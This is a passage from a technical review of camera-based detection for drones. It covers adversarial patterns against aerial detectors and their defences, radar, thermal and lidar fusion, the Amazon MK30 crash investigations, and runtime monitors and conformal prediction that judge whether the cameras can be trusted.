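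The patterns reduced the average objectness score by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the design. Assuming an unmarked car scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the average score would fall below the threshold in nine of the eleven combinations filmed. The roof patterns cut the score by 66% and 71% even on cars moving through sun and shade.

In digital tests on the side street, the strips worked better than the roof pattern, cutting the score by 81% compared with 71%. When the designs were printed and filmed, the roof pattern worked better, cutting the score by 66% to 80%, while the strips cut it by only 57% on one car and 25% on another. Woo and Lee suggest that strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which changes with small placement errors and shifts in viewpoint, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car.

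In their filmed tests, Du and colleagues compared cars carrying adversarial patterns with bare cars but omitted an important control, a random print of the same size. In their digital tests, a random roof pattern alone cut the score by 29% on the side street and 51% in the car park. Part of the effect on film may therefore come from covering the roof with any sheet. The recordings contain thousands of frames but only three cars, so they show that the attack can work but provide little evidence of how often it would.

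The 2026 study by Woo and Lee does not add to this evidence. All eleven figures in its table of physical results come from Du and colleagues, whom Woo and Lee cite, and its new results are digital.

### Changing the background and leaving the target alone

A contextual background attack puts the pattern around or beneath the target, which stays unmarked and fully visible. *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this attack by placing 18 model aircraft, at a scale of 1:400, on printed patterns and photographing them from above. It used 20 detectors and ignored any detection with a confidence below 0.2.

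When the pattern was made for the detector under test, ten of the 20 detectors found none of the aircraft. The other ten found some, but with average confidences of at most 0.44. On plain backgrounds, the average confidences of the 20 detectors ranged from 0.71 to almost 1.

Some patterns also worked well against detectors they were not made for. One made for YOLOv5n stopped seven other detectors from detecting anything and cut Swin Transformer's average confidence from 0.998 to 0.029. But a pattern made for YOLOv2 barely affected several of the YOLOv5 detectors. The researchers think a weak detector gives the program too little to learn from.

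In a separate comparison, Lian and colleagues tested patterns from their 2022 method in the same position and at the same size as the new ones, and the older patterns barely affected detection. The new patterns must therefore do more than add ordinary clutter. The detectors had apparently learned to use the surroundings as well as the aircraft's shape, much as networks learn shortcuts from sky backgrounds.

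An attack of this kind is a pessimistic test of clutter, because farmland and rooftops are not arranged to defeat a network. The share of model aircraft that went undetected therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of real intruders that a detector would miss over a town. The attack does confirm that an uncovered target with good contrast can go undetected because of its surroundings.

The scale also limits what the result means in practice. At full size, the pattern beneath an airliner with a 34 m wingspan would have to be roughly as wide as the aircraft, and the drone would view it through much more air than in a laboratory. A mat around a landing pad is far more practical. The attack hardly applies to an intruder in flight, because an attacker can't place a pattern in the sky behind it, and the ground behind it changes as the two aircraft move.

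A detector that performs well in bad weather is not necessarily robust to adversarial patterns. In the benchmark by Mei and colleagues, YOLOv5 ranked first in fog, rain and snow but was not among the five most robust detectors against the contextual background attack. A different detector did best against each of the four kinds of patch they tested.

### Whether distance protects the detector

The targets in these experiments were all cars or parked aircraft seen from above. The experiments did not test detection of runways or intruders in flight, so the results can be applied to those tasks only by inference, and distance is the main difficulty.

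A pattern loses detail with distance. With ViSafe's lenses, the sheet that Du and colleagues put on car roofs would cover about 45 by 32 pixels at 60 m, but only 4 by 3 at 700 m. At that distance, each pixel would average an area 30 cm across, so any finer detail would merge into one colour. Haze also reduces the contrast of the remaining pattern.

A pattern without fine detail can still interfere with detection. The smoothest pattern that Woo and Lee tried was almost a single colour, yet in digital tests it lowered the objectness score by 47%, compared with 79% for their standard pattern and 21% for a random one. That pattern was designed to be smooth, so a detailed pattern blurred by distance might lower the score less.

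A smaller disturbance is also enough to hide a faint target. If the detection threshold is 0.5, a car that scores 0.9 is missed only when its score falls by more than 44%, while an intruder that scores 0.55 is missed when its score falls by just over 9%. The random roof pattern lowered scores by more than that.

At long range, an attacker can hide an aircraft without an adversarial pattern, by using paint or lamps to match its brightness to the background. This can bring its contrast close to zero. It works against every detector and against people, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network. The match is hard to keep as the light and background change, but at 700 m this method is a more credible threat than a printed pattern that the camera cannot resolve.

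Adversarial patterns are most credible as a threat when the camera is close to the ground, during low-level search and the last part of a landing. For detect and avoid at the required ranges, low contrast is the larger problem, whether or not it is deliberate.

### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled attacked images to the training set. It commonly reduces accuracy on ordinary images by some amount, because the network has to stop relying on clues that are useful but easy to disturb. A target of a dozen pixels offers few other clues, so the loss could be larger for distant aircraft. Lian and colleagues found in their 2022 benchmark that the patch patterns looked very different depending on the detector's design and on whether the patch lay on or beside the target, so training against one kind may not protect against another.

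A second defence finds suspicious patches and removes them before detection. Woo and Lee describe a 2024 method by Jing and colleagues that does this with no prior knowledge of the attack. They also cite a 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, which found that locating patches accurately does not guarantee that the detector recovers the objects. The filter can also reduce performance when there is no attack, because market stalls and painted roofs can look like patches, and removing one may remove a real target next to it. If the filter erased one in 20 real targets, a recall of 0.38 would fall to 0.36.

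Checking that detections agree from one image to the next helps little, because a printed pattern stays in place. Woo and Lee also cite work that extends printed patterns to trackers. Earlier images are more useful when the drone detected the object before it was close enough to resolve the pattern. A car that the system has tracked from 300 m should not vanish at 60 m in plain view, so the drone could treat the area where it lost the track as occupied. It would then abandon more landings, because it would also lose track of cars that drive away under trees.

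Running several different detectors makes an attack harder but multiplies the computing required. Different detectors can also fail together, as the pattern that blinded seven other detectors shows. A different kind of sensor, such as radar, gives a more independent check because it does not respond to printed colours.

An attacker who knows about a defence can design around it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated two published defences for image classifiers in this way. Woo and Lee recommend several defences for aerial detectors but test none of them.

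### Designing the test

A developer should first decide which attacker to consider, including the attacker's access and knowledge of the network. The developer should then film the same scene with the target in four versions: bare, covered with a plain sheet, covered with a random print and covered with the adversarial pattern. The plain sheet and random print show how much of the drop in detection comes from covering the target or adding clutter. Results should be counted by car, site and flight, as they are by encounter in other tests. If a detector misses 12 of 20 cars with the adversarial pattern and 8 of 20 with random prints, the difference could easily be chance.

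The flights should cover the heights at which the drone makes decisions, because a pattern that fails to deceive it at 100 m may succeed at 30 m. For a landing system, testers should record whether the drone descends onto an obstacle or how far it misplaces the runway's edge. They can ignore a drop in confidence that changes neither.

After adding a defence, testers need to develop a new adversarial pattern against the defended system. Retraining changes the weights, so an old pattern may fail only because it was fitted to the old network. Testers should also repeat the ordinary tests above and below the horizon at the same false alarm rate as before. Haze is far more common than sabotage, so a defence that helps the system detect a few marked cars but makes it miss faint intruder aircraft over farmland would make most aircraft less safe.

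## Adding radar, thermal and other sensors

A vision network cannot detect an intruder whose pixels match the background, but a thermal sensor or radar may still detect it. The extra sensor's value depends on whether it works in the encounters where the camera fails. Average miss rates don't show this, because rain, distance and ground clutter can degrade several sensors at once.

### Thermal and event cameras

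A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects emit, which increases with temperature. It works without daylight and can reveal an aircraft that is as bright as the sky behind it in visible light, if the two differ in temperature.

Thermal contrast can vanish too. As the ground warms in the morning sun and cools in the evening, it can reach the same temperature as an aircraft's skin. Suppose the camera's noise equals a temperature difference of 0.05°C, and a drone fills a tenth of one pixel. A drone 5°C warmer than the ground changes the pixel by 0.5°C, ten times the noise, but a drone only 0.5°C warmer changes it by 0.05°C, no more than the noise. Warm surroundings also produce clutter. Ding and colleagues describe a set of infrared drone images in which heat from mountainsides and buildings interferes with detection.

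Thermal sensors also usually have fewer pixels. With the same field of view, an intruder 183 m from a 640-pixel-wide thermal sensor would span as many pixels as one 700 m from AirTrack's 2,448-pixel-wide camera. A hot engine can stand out at longer range, but only as a dot without a recognisable shape. Infrared passes through thin haze better than visible light does, though thick fog weakens both.

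Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes by a set proportion. It responds within microseconds, which avoids motion blur. But an intruder on a collision course hardly moves in the image, and with a threshold of 15%, a target with a contrast of 0.04 would trigger no events even if it did move. Over farmland, every passing hedge triggers events. FRED, a dataset that *LRDDv3* reviews, contains more than seven hours of paired ordinary and event recordings of five drone models. Its cameras were stationary, so it does not test a moving camera over busy ground.

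### Radar and lidar

A radar transmits radio waves and measures an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return, which is 4.7 microseconds for an object 700 m away. The shift in the echo's frequency gives the closing speed. A single camera measures both distance and closing speed badly. Radar also works without light, and haze hardly affects it.

Radar measures direction less precisely than a camera. A radar with a wavelength of 1.25 cm and an antenna 20 cm wide has a beam of about 3.6 degrees, which spans 44 m at a range of 700 m. One ViSafe camera pixel spans 0.3 m at that range. Doubling the range also cuts the strength of the radar echo to a sixteenth.

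A wide radar beam causes the most trouble when the intruder is below the horizon, because the beam also hits ground at the same distance. If each square metre of farmland has a radar cross-section of 0.01 square metres, a patch 44 m wide and 10 m deep returns as much energy as a target of 4.4 square metres, which would hide the echo from a small drone.

Radar can often separate an intruder from the ground behind it by speed. In the earlier example of two aircraft meeting at right angles, each flying at 50 m/s, the intruder closes at 71 m/s while the ground in that direction closes at only 35 m/s, so a filter can remove the ground and keep the intruder. But a hovering helicopter or a crane closes at the same speed as the ground around it, so the same filter may remove it.

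Lidar times a laser pulse in the same way. Its beam is far narrower, so it can measure height or the position of a branch to within centimetres, by day or night. Successive pulses 0.1 degrees apart strike points 9 cm apart at 50 m, but 1.2 m apart at 700 m, where a small drone can go undetected between them. Raindrops and dust scatter the pulses, which weakens the true echo and can add false ones at closer range. Lidar therefore suits landing better than finding distant aircraft.

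### Transponders and microphones

A drone can receive an intruder's radio signals equally well in haze and over farmland, but only if the intruder is transmitting. According to Katz and colleagues, a transponder's reply carries the aircraft's identity and altitude, and the reply's delay gives its distance, but its direction is hard to measure. ADS-B adds a position from satellite navigation, which a collision avoidance system must check by interrogating the aircraft before relying on it.

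Microphones can detect an intruding aircraft that has no transponder. They weigh little and cover every direction around the drone. PANCAS, the subject of the FAA report on slow drones mentioned earlier, is an acoustic system, and the delivery company Zipline has developed one for its own drones.

Microphones indicate direction much less precisely than cameras do, and sound arrives late. If a light aircraft and a 60-knot drone approach head-on at a combined 87 m/s, sound that leaves the aircraft 1,000 m away takes 2.7 seconds to reach the drone. By then the aircraft is 235 m closer. Ding and colleagues name background noise and short range as the main weaknesses of acoustic detection, and a drone adds the noise of its own propellers. Public recordings provide little evidence of how much propeller noise affects detection. One dataset that *LRDDv3* reviews has 90 audio clips of drones, helicopters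 and background noise, but its sensors were stationary.

Microphones and transponder receivers can also fail together. A glider may carry no transponder and is nearly silent.

### Combining pixels, features or tracks

Raw-data fusion merges the sensors' images before detection. The simplest way is a weighted average:

fused brightness = α × thermal brightness + (1 − α) × visible brightness

Jahan, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection*, warn that fusing images with fixed weights often suppresses the target, and that misaligned images produce ghosts. For example, an aircraft that is 4% darker than the sky in the visible image and 4% brighter in the thermal one disappears when the two are averaged equally. If the thermal camera fails and delivers plain grey, averaging halves the contrast the aircraft had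 in the visible image, and a network trained on fused images receives inputs that differ from its training data.

Alignment is critical for small targets. *LER-YOLO* (Hou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists vibration, lens distortion and cameras that expose at different moments among the causes of misalignment. If a drone turns at 30 degrees per second and its two cameras expose 20 milliseconds apart, their images are offset by 0.6 degrees. At ViSafe's resolution, that is 24 pixels, which is more than the width of a 14-pixel intruder.

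Feature fusion passes each image through its own early layers and combines the results. The network that Hou and colleagues designed shifts the visible features to line up with the thermal ones. It then estimates a reliability R, between 0 and 1, for each place in the image and multiplies the visible features by it. One part of the training penalty is, in essence:

R × d − λ log R

Here d is the difference between the visible and thermal features, and λ is a constant. The expression is smallest when R equals λ/d, up to a maximum of 1. If λ is 0.1, visible features that differ from the thermal ones by 0.1 keep their full weight, and those that differ by 0.5 keep a fifth of their weight.

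This limits the damage from misalignment but may have a drawback. When an aircraft is as warm as its background, it shows up in the visible features but not in the thermal ones. Because that difference is large, this part of the penalty pushes the network to give less weight to the only evidence of the aircraft. The rest of the training may correct for that. A feature-fusion network also needs training examples with one input blanked out, or it won't be trained to handle a failed camera.

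In track fusion, each sensor finds and follows targets by itself, so the camera's tracks continue if the radar fails. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, builds tracks from each source, matches those of the same aircraft by identity or proximity, and uses the best source for each target. A one-degree misalignment displaces a track by only 12 m at 700 m, so the tracks will usually still match, although they may not if two aircraft are close together.

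The disadvantage is that a target faint in both sensors may never produce a track. Suppose each sensor needs a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.5 to report a target, and an intruder gives 2.5 in both. Neither sensor is likely to report it. Combining the two signals before detection gives √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5, if the noise in the two sensors is independent.

### Visible and thermal images of drones

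Hou and colleagues compared single cameras with simple forms of fusion on a public set of misaligned drone images, using only detectors from the YOLOv5 family.

| Input | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Visible only | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| Thermal only | 91.1% | 76.5% |
| Both, concatenated | 95.5% | 82.1% |
| Both, added | 94.7% | 82.7% |

The visible detector misses 23.9% of the drones and the thermal one 23.5%. If those misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same drone only 5.6% of the time. The fused detectors miss 17% to 18%, about three times that rate, but some of these may not be joint misses, because a fused network makes its own mistakes and part of its gain went into higher precision. The reliability method raised average precision slightly, from 87.8% with ordinary fusion to 89.7%.

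Jahan and colleagues tested fusion on air-to-air images of fixed-wing drones. The images came from a dataset of 147,417, divided equally among a zoom camera, a wide-angle camera and a thermal camera. One method aligns the images, then uses edges from the visible image to sharpen the thermal one. It reached an mAP of 97.65%, 2.13% higher than the visible camera alone. Another method, which weights each camera by its estimated reliability, had the highest recall, at 98.64%.

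Results on this dataset leave so little room for improvement that they are weak evidence about faint targets. Every image contains exactly one drone, so the dataset also can't be used to measure how often the detector raises a false alarm over empty ground. Fusion also lowers resolution here, because the program reshapes the visible image to fit the thermal camera's coarser grid. Based on the two cameras' fields of view, a drone 14 pixels wide in the visible image would be about 8 pixels wide in the fused one.

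*LRDDv3* is a harder dataset. It has 102,532 visible images from 128 video clips, filmed on 17 days over eight months, and 29,630 of the images are paired with a thermal image. Rain accounts for 24% of the images and snow for 1%. Most of the drones are within 50 m.

Its published tests use only the visible images. A YOLOv11 detector had an mAP of 0.543 with the images reduced to 640 pixels and 0.822 at 1,920 pixels. A developer whose detector shrinks its images may therefore gain more by keeping more of the original resolution than by adding a thermal camera.

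The thermal labels in *LRDDv3* are a weak point for evaluating fusion. A program copied them from the visible images, and people then reviewed them. A drone that only the thermal camera picked up could easily have no label, even though detecting such drones is the main reason to add the camera. Researchers cannot readily check this yet because the project page lists data access as on hold.

None of these three studies tests radar. Ding and colleagues describe a dataset, MMAUD, that combines stereo cameras with microphone arrays and several kinds of radar. A tester could use it to count how often the sensors miss the same drone.

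### When both sensors miss the same intruder

Suppose a camera misses 10% of intruders and a radar misses 5%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. But a small drone flying low and slowly over a town is hard for both, because it is faint and cluttered in the image and its echo is mixed with the ground's. Suppose one encounter in ten is of this kind, and the overall rates stay the same:

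| Encounters | Share | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both | 10% | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| All others | 90% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | 10% | 5% | 1.9% |

The overall joint miss rate is 0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 1.9%, nearly four times what it would be if the misses were independent. Hard encounters account for 95% of the joint misses. An operator that flew only over such towns would have a joint miss rate of 18%.

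It doesn't take a strong link to produce this. The general formula is:

joint miss rate = c r + ρ √[c (1 − c) r (1 − r)]

Here c and r are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the example ρ is only 0.21. At worst, the camera misses every intruder that the radar misses, so the joint miss rate is 5% and the camera adds nothing to the radar's recall.

Testing the two sensors separately cannot show how correlated their misses are, so the developer has to fly both in the same encounters. To show with 95% confidence that both sensors miss in fewer than 1% of encounters, the developer needs 299 independent encounters without a joint miss.

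Accepting a report from either sensor also adds up their false alarms. Suppose the camera raises 0.3 an hour and the radar 0.4, and each false track lasts five seconds:

| Rule | Intruders missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 0.3 an hour |
| Radar alone | 5% | 0.4 an hour |
| Either sensor is enough | 1.9% | 0.7 an hour |
| Both must agree | 13.1% | About one in 3,000 hours |

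Each sensor alone would meet the limit of 0.5 false alarms an hour in Amazon's competition, but the two together would exceed it. Raising their thresholds to meet the limit would push the miss rate above 1.9%. The last figure in the table is optimistic because it assumes that false tracks coincide only by chance, when a bird can produce one in both sensors at once.

A compromise is to lower the camera's detection threshold only in the part of the image where the radar has detected something. ViSafe's cameras cover 220 degrees, so a window 5 degrees wide is one forty-fourth of that view and contains far less background that could cause false alarms. The benefit is smaller if the radar detection is in the direction of a town, where most of the camera's false alarms already occur.

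### Amazon's crashes at Pendleton

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers in mid-air at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, one at 217 ft and the other four minutes later at 183 ft (Bloomberg, via Claims Journal, *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*, 2025). According to NTSB documents reviewed by Bloomberg, the drones crashed because faulty lidar readings led the software to treat them as landed. A software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain.

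Rain's role in the crashes is disputed. Claims Journal describes light rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The official probable cause, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, is a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, with no mention of rain or lidar. The crashes are therefore good evidence that one wrong height reading could shut down the propellers, but they reveal little about how lidar performs in rain.

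The previous model, the MK27, had two switches underneath that closed on contact with the ground. Its software accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors, the switches and the lidar, indicated one. If each sensor falsely indicated a landing once in 1,000 flights, independently of the others, two would be wrong on the same flight about three times per million flights. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. It disputes that they would have prevented the crashes and told Bloomberg that it had found other ways to provide the same information.

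Amazon paused commercial deliveries in January 2025. It attributed the pause to interference from dust near Phoenix and said the crashes were not the main reason. The FAA approved changes to the drone's altitude sensing on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. According to Amazon, the drone now uses several inputs so that a single wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but its spokesperson declined to describe how this works.

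### The crane at Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on delivery flights struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reproduces the agency's records, gives the sequence for the first drone. Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstructions at 6:58 am and found none in the way. A crew put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The drone hit it at 9:49, and the next scan was not due until about midday.

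The weather doesn't explain the collision, which happened in daylight with calm wind and visibility of 10 miles (16 km). With ViSafe's lenses, a 1 m thick section of boom would cover 14 pixels at 163 m, a distance the MK30 flies in about five seconds at its cruising speed of 67 mph. Haze would remove only about 4% of the boom's contrast over that distance. The MK30's own cameras may have lower resolution.

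The second drone set off more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025), a blog post that reprints both NTSB narratives, shows it flying east at about 200 ft, then dropping to about 60 ft in four seconds before contact ended. FLYING says it is unclear whether the drop came before the impact. It probably came after, because the drop was nearly as fast as free fall, which would take three seconds, and the last recorded position was beyond the crane. The narratives do not explain why Amazon launched a second drone along the route where it had just lost one.

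The recorded heights don't match either. The first drone's data ends at a height of about 200 ft, when the drone was about 150 ft from the crane. The crane operator estimated the top of the crane at 197 ft and the impacts at 150 to 165 ft. Either at least one of these figures is wrong, or the drone descended after its data stopped.

The NTSB's factual report gives no probable cause. It also omits the facts most important to a designer: whether the cameras recorded the boom, whether the software detected it, and whether obstacle avoidance was active during cruise. According to FLYING, the MK30 is designed to make an emergency landing when it meets an unexpected obstacle, and it uses onboard sensors to find a clear spot.

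Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that both agencies would investigate and that Amazon planned to resume deliveries two days after the collisions. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025), the FAA confirmed in its early statement only that the crane was stationary and that nobody was hurt.

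Amazon's internal review concluded that "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them", according to AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. The company said it would change its procedures to allow for moving obstacles. Two drones hit the crane in clear daylight, so the review's conclusion is hard to accept unless the technology was not required to detect cranes during cruise. In that case, the twice-daily scan was the main protection.

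A second sensor might not have prevented the collisions. A crane sends no transponder signal, and a radar that filters out everything approaching at the same speed as the ground would discard it, unless the radar could also measure that the boom was well above the ground. A second drone with the same sensors and software is not an independent check, because whatever caused the first failure was probably still there nine minutes later.

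Thin obstacles are even harder. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's yard in Waco, Texas, and then made an emergency landing. FLYING reports that the FAA is investigating but the NTSB is not.

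## Recognising in flight that the cameras cannot be relied on

Even an aircraft with several sensors will sometimes fly where its cameras are no use, and it needs a way to identify those conditions. A detector outputs no boxes whether the sky is empty or it has missed an aircraft, so a miss produces no low confidence score. *TRIM* (2026), a study of lidar detectors for cars, calls this failure silent because the planning software gets no sign that anything is missing.

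The boxes a detector still reports are also a poor guide to whether it can be relied on. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), simulated fog made a drone detector lose all its confident correct detections, but the boxes it still reported fitted the drones as well as before. A second detector, trained on foggy images, still gave many correct detections a confidence near 0.8 in the thickest fog. A well-placed, confident box therefore doesn't show that the air is clear or that the detector has found everything else. The monitor, which is the program that decides whether the aircraft should trust its detector, has to measure the scene as well as check the detector's output.

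### Calibrated confidence and geometric checks

A detector's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its boxes contain real targets, so that about 80% of the boxes scored 0.8 contain one. Developers can correct the scores using images held back from training. If only 600 of 1,000 boxes scored near 0.9 contain real targets, the program replaces 0.9 with 0.6. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) reports that raw scores often need this correction. The correction holds only in conditions like those in the held-back images, and it can't help when the detector misses a target, because a target without a box has no score to correct.

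Runways allow a further check because their shape is known. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to estimate the position of each runway corner and the likely error, σ. The training penalty is, in essence:

error² / (2σ²) + log σ

This is smallest when σ equals the size of the actual error, so training discourages the network from overstating or understating it. On ordinary images, the estimates were slightly overconfident, and the researchers suggest increasing σ by about 20%.

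The network could be badly wrong but still confident on unusual images, so the researchers added a consistency test from satellite navigation. The runway's four corners give eight image coordinates. Solving for the aircraft's position and attitude uses six, which leaves two to test whether the corners fit together. The test clearly showed the mismatch when the researchers moved the far end of the runway by 184 m. But if all the corners shift together, they can still fit a view of the runway from somewhere else, and the test then misses the error.

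*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large an error such a test could miss. In the paper's simulation, with the aircraft 2 km from the runway, the bound on the error in distance along the approach exceeded 700 m, but it fell below 140 m when other instruments supplied the aircraft's attitude. At 1 km, using 30 points along the runway instead of four corners cut the bound from over 400 m to under 26 m. These figures assume that each point fails independently, once in 10,000 times. Haze could easily spoil many points at once, and nobody has yet measured the real failure rate for a neural network.

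An intruder offers no such check, because the ownship knows neither its shape nor where it should be.

### Disagreement between models

A second detector can reveal an object that the first one missed, as long as it doesn't miss the same object. In *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023), a second detector looked for body parts, and a part that belonged to no reported person suggested that the first detector had missed someone. This found some of the missed people but also produced some false detections. A single network trained to find both people and body parts also worked, and it needs less computing. A distant aircraft, however, appears too small in the image for a detector to find its parts.

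Zouzou and colleagues saw no clear link between one YOLO detector's accuracy in placing boxes and another's on the same runway images. This is encouraging, but both detectors found nearly every runway, so the result concerns box placement and not missed runways. In thick fog, two detectors may agree because both miss the runway.

### Unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection looks for images unlike those in the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two other kinds of monitor on a runway detector, using 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that the detector had not trained on. The detector made an error in 20% of the images. A box counted as wrong if its overlap with the runway was below 0.7. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's results.

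| Monitor | What it checks | Faulty images caught | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Aircraft's position and attitude against the stated limits | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | Brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and edges | 20% | 19% |
| Network features | Values in the detector's last layer against those for correct detections | 20% | 8% |
| All three | | 48% | 39% |

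The monitors catch different errors, as Dario and colleagues stress. But the first two were hardly better than chance on these images, because a monitor that rejected 20% of images at random would also catch about 20% of the faulty ones. Only the network features clearly separated good images from bad. The researchers consider the false rejections too frequent for a safety-critical system.

The image-property monitor did much better at recognising altered images. In the thickest simulated fog it caught 96% of the faulty images, but it also rejected 94% of the good ones, effectively disabling the detector. That may be acceptable where fog is rare. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the test closest to a dirty lens, it caught only 16% of the faulty images.

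The feature monitor examines the values behind each reported box, so it cannot catch a missed target, which has no box. Researchers in automated driving are trying to solve this by reading the network's activity across the whole image. *LFA* (2026) trains a monitor to flag any image in which the detector missed at least one object. It does not use mean average precision as the training target, because averaging can hide a single miss. *TRIM* follows the activity over several scans. For an intruder of a dozen pixels, such a monitor would more likely detect that the scene is difficult than that it contains a missed aircraft, but that would be enough to decide whether to trust the camera.

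### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a network's output, sized to cover the network's error with a chosen probability. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) sets out the standard method. The developer measures the network's errors on n labelled examples that it did not train on, and sorts them by size. For a 90% success rate, the margin is the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, that is the 90th smallest error. If the next image comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the margin.

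Zouzou and colleagues used this to enlarge runway boxes until they contained the whole runway, aiming for 70% of cases. They set each side's margin for a 92.5% success rate, so that the four sides together would fail at most 30% of the time. The enlarged boxes contained the runway in 74% to 77% of cases and were on average 11% to 16% longer on each side. A landing system would need a much higher rate and therefore larger boxes. The test images came from the same dataset as the calibration images, so the result doesn't show what happens in fog or at night.

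*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers calibrated position estimates on seven runs, then flew with a different controller. Margins of 8 to 12 cm contained the error in 716 of 790 samples, or 90.6%, against a target of 90%. All 790 samples came from one flight, so they are weak evidence that the margins would hold on others.

Larger changes can break the guarantee. On general photographs, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that coverage fell as fog thickened. A developer can instead calibrate for the worst expected conditions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), also a study outside aviation, shows that this maintains coverage but makes the margins much wider than most conditions need.

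A margin around a box doesn't help when the detector misses the intruder entirely, but the same method can set the detection threshold so that 95% of the intruders in the calibration data score above it. This guarantees a recall of 95% only on average, so the detector could still miss every intruder in haze if haze is rare in the calibration data. Separate thresholds for haze and clear air would expose the problem, but the aircraft would need a way to detect which of the two it was flying in.

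### Measuring the view directly

An aircraft with a map can estimate visibility from a landmark on the skyline. Rearranging Koschmieder's law gives:

V = 3.912 R / ln(C0 / C)

Suppose a dark wood 2 km away has a contrast of 0.8 with the horizon sky when seen close up, and 0.2 in the current image. The visibility is then 5.6 km, and an intruder at 700 m with an inherent contrast of 0.3 would have an apparent contrast of 0.18 against the sky. The monitor can compare this apparent contrast with the lowest contrast at which the detector passed its tests. The method needs a suitable landmark and daylight, and it assumes that the haze is even.

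A more direct test would be to paste a faint artificial aircraft into a copy of the live image and see whether the detector finds it. This tests the detector against the current noise and clutter, which are already in the image. The program would have to fade the aircraft to match the haze, and the test would not reveal dirt on the lens, because the program pastes the aircraft over it. Real aircraft that broadcast their position can also serve as reference targets, but in quiet airspace they may be hours apart.

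Glare is easier to predict, because the time and the aircraft's position and heading determine where the sun is in the image. The monitor can also count the pixels that have reached maximum brightness.

A small patch of dirt or water on the lens can hide an intruder while hardly changing the image's average sharpness. A raindrop that blurs a patch 100 pixels across covers only 0.16% of one of AirTrack's images. An intruder on a collision course hardly moves in the image, so it can stay hidden behind the drop. An aircraft 14 pixels wide at 700 m does not become wider than the patch until it is 98 m away, about one second before impact at a closing speed of 87 m/s. The monitor should therefore look for small areas that stay blurred while the scene moves behind them.

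Background texture must also be measured separately in each direction. Most forward-looking cameras have some ground in view, so an alarm for clutter anywhere in the image would almost always be on. A map of the directions in which the detector is currently weak would be more useful, because the aircraft could avoid turning that way or point another sensor there.

### How often a good monitor is wrong

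Suppose viewing is unusable 1% of the time, and a monitor catches 95% of that time but also raises a false alarm during 5% of usable time. In 100 hours of flight:

| Viewing | Hours | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Usable | 99 | 4.95 | 94.05 |
| Total | 100 | 5.9 | 94.1 |

The monitor's alarm is on 5.9% of the time, and 84% of that time is false alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the time the alarm is on to 1.4% and the false share to 34%. When Dario and colleagues' three monitors were used together, 41% of the images triggered an alarm, and 76% of those alarms were false.

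Whether the monitor is worth this depends on how often conditions are unusable. For example, a system might have a risk ratio of 0.20 in usable conditions and 1 in unusable ones, with encounters spread evenly over time. If conditions are unusable 1% of the time, the overall ratio is 0.208, and even a perfect monitor and fallback could lower it by only 0.01. If they are unusable 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.36, which exceeds F3442's limit of 0.30. A monitor that detects 95% of the unusable time would lower the ratio to 0.17, provided the fallback removes the risk whenever the monitor flags conditions as unusable.

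### Run-time assurance

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes what should happen when a safety monitor trips. It is meant for functions that developers have not built to the usual aviation standards, including neural networks. The monitor tracks the function or the aircraft's behaviour. When either crosses a trigger threshold, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function that the developer has assured to the necessary level. The threshold sits inside an outer limit, and the system has failed if the aircraft crosses that limit. The gap between the two has to leave enough time for the recovery.

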